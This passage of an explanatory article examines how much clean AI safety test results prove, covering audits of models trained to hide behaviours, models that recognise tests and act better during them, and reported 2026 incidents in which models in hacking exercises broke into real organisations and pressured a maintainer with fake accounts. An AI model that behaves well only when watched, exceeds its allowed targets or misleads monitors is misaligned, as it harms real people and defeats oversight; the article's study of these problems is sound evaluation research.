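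The test prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be closer to what a malicious user would write. Without evidence linking the test to real use, clean answers can't establish an upper limit on the harm a model does outside the test, however many there are.

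### What a skilled tester adds

A skilled tester who adapts to the model's answers can learn more in one attempt than from thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose the tester gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11 (10% / 90%), which makes it about as strong as evidence as a clean result on 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the tester also gets harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.67 (10% / 15%), and a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

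Kaur warns against counting each message in an expert's attempt as a separate trial. If the expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, that is one trial. A second trial would mean starting again, preferably with a different expert.

To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, testers need a "positive control", a model they already know to be dangerous. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did a related check on a monitor that looks for cheating during tests. Its staff ran the monitor on examples of cheating they had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed, and they presented the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds.

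### Models with planted defects

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built positive controls on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, and in all four they trained the model not to admit to the behaviour.

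An AI agent then questioned each model at length and submitted ten predictions of the model's hidden behaviour. A second AI system judged whether any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI system to write many varied openings of texts for the investigated model to continue.

If an auditor caught 58% of defects and raised no false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance of a defect from 10% to 4.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other results from AuditBench.

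| Investigation | Success rate | Chance of a defect after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, models with the easiest training | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Average over the tools, models with the hardest training | 22.2% | 8.0% |

An auditor of a new model doesn't know which row applies. On the models that were hardest to investigate, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat. Detection also varied by behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

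Sometimes the agent had the evidence and misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. A tool gave the agent summaries that described this directly, but the agent mistook the growing enthusiasm for flattery.

The 58% figure doesn't carry over to a real audit. The agent knew that somebody had planted a behaviour, so it had no reason to stop looking and conclude that the model was fine. It also had ten guesses, and a list of ten possible defects would not help a company much.

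More basically, the agent could never return a clean result. It would have made ten predictions even about a sound model, all of them wrong. Using it as an auditor would require a rule for deciding which predictions to take seriously, and any such rule would discard some correct ones. The experiment therefore doesn't give a false alarm rate, and the 4.5% figure is based on the generous assumption that this rate is zero.

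Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that arises by accident. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a real audit could use stronger investigators and take longer. In an earlier exercise they cite, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model.

### When a model recognises the test

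A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves better in tests than in use, as it may, for example, if it recognises the test.

Testers can't rely on a model to say when it recognizes a test. According to AISI figures cited in *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

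Recognising a test doesn't weaken the evidence if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance" and complains that Anthropic doesn't report enough to judge it. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are more aware of their situation than its other recent models. It examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and found that awareness of a test influenced at least one choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

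Some evidence suggests that models look better when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they increased it.

A clean result could be much weaker evidence if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises nine test prompts in ten and never gives a harmful answer to those. Harm rates of 1% and 0.5% in use would become 0.1% and 0.05% in the test. A clean result on 520 prompts would then lower the probability of the higher rate from 10% to only 7.9%, compared with 0.8% if the model recognised none of them. If it recognised every prompt, a clean result would show nothing about the harm rate in use, however many prompts there were. This example is deliberately pessimistic,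 since a model that considers whether it is in a test may well behave as it would have anyway.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' inner workings, so that they can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, and test how it behaves without that awareness. Apollo Research would benefit from that access, but the argument follows from the figures. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers has no good way to tell a sound model from one that recognises the test and behaves well only during it.

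### Tests that reached real systems

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, because it may think its actions have no real consequences. This happened in 2026, when a model treated other people's computers as part of a test.

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

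In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

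AISI had a similar incident in the same month, although it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

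Most safety reviews don't change the actual risk while they are under way, but these tests raised it. Both organisations had also switched off safeguards that ship with the public models, so they could measure what the models could do. AISI paused its most dangerous tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and was resuming most of its work.

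The incidents also showed how much the earlier clean tests had missed. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its intended limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Five attempts at that exercise would almost certainly have exposed the problem. By contrast, a random sample of 520 of the 141,006 earlier runs would have had a 98% chance of including none of the six bad ones.

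Anthropic's search for incidents could also miss some, and it first missed a fourth incident in a set of runs that Anthropic hadn't known to include. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. Finding those four is some evidence that the search worked, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. That evidence is weaker if Anthropic designed the search with those four in mind.

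Newer models did better in Anthropic's reconstruction. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the figure implies for real systems. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test.

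If testers suspect that a model recognised a test, they should discount a clean result more than a bad one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations even where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

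### Whether there is a standard to fail

Some critics think these calculations are premature because nobody has defined a sound model. David Manheim makes this argument in a 2023 essay, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. Engineers can test a metal rod because its specification gives the load it must bear and the temperatures it must withstand, so the rod can fail the test. AI models have no comparable specification of what they must and must not do, or where people may use them. Manheim concludes that until such a standard exists, checking a model's safety is "meaningless".

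Readers of the essay raised good objections. A rod that can hold up a car is just as strong without a written standard, although using it untested would be foolish. People can also recognise many dangers without a formal definition. If skilled testers try and fail to make a model do something plainly dangerous, that is evidence that it is hard to do, even if no standard exists. In reply, Manheim accepted that a vague idea of danger allows a vague idea of safety, and directed the criticism at companies that call a model safe without saying what would make it unsafe.

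Every test that counts harmful answers relies on a rule for what is harmful, and a stricter rule gives a higher harm rate for the same model. A clean result therefore means that the model gave no answers in the test that were harmful under that rule, and a company that reports the result without the rule hasn't said what it tested for.

Anthropic's incidents show this difficulty. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after studying the same runs in more depth, it called the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness and a tendency to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. The closer study explains much of the change, but the first verdict was also easier to reach because the company had no written limit to compare the models' conduct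 with.

Developers can reply that a clean test was never meant to show by itself that a model is safe. Several, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have adopted safety cases, in which tests are only one part of the argument. Anthropic also relies on monitors and other safeguards when the public uses its models, and says that those on one public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. However, one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's stated reasons led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

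Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support safety cases for AI but think developers have adopted the name without enough of the method. In their view, the published work mostly treats a model as safe to release because its developer can't find a problem at the end of development. Aircraft makers test engines, for example by firing birds into them, but base their confidence on decisions made throughout the design. An AI developer could similarly explain how it chose training data and methods to keep a dangerous ability from arising. That would give people a reason to expect a clean result before anyone ran the test, though a weaker one than for an engine, because nobody yet understands training well enough.

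Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, are more critical. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to end in disaster if it is built with the current level of understanding. They reviewed five companies' safety policies, in versions from 2023 to early 2025, and found that none of the companies properly allowed for tests that miss a danger. Some companies treated a model's measured ability as the most it could do, even though tests can only establish a minimum. None stated how much risk would remain after every precaution. The companies have since revised some of these policies.

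Companies could answer part of this criticism with little effort by publishing how many independent trials they ran, what they counted as harmful, and how often the same test detects a model known to be defective. Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the nine reports included information on how similar the trials were.
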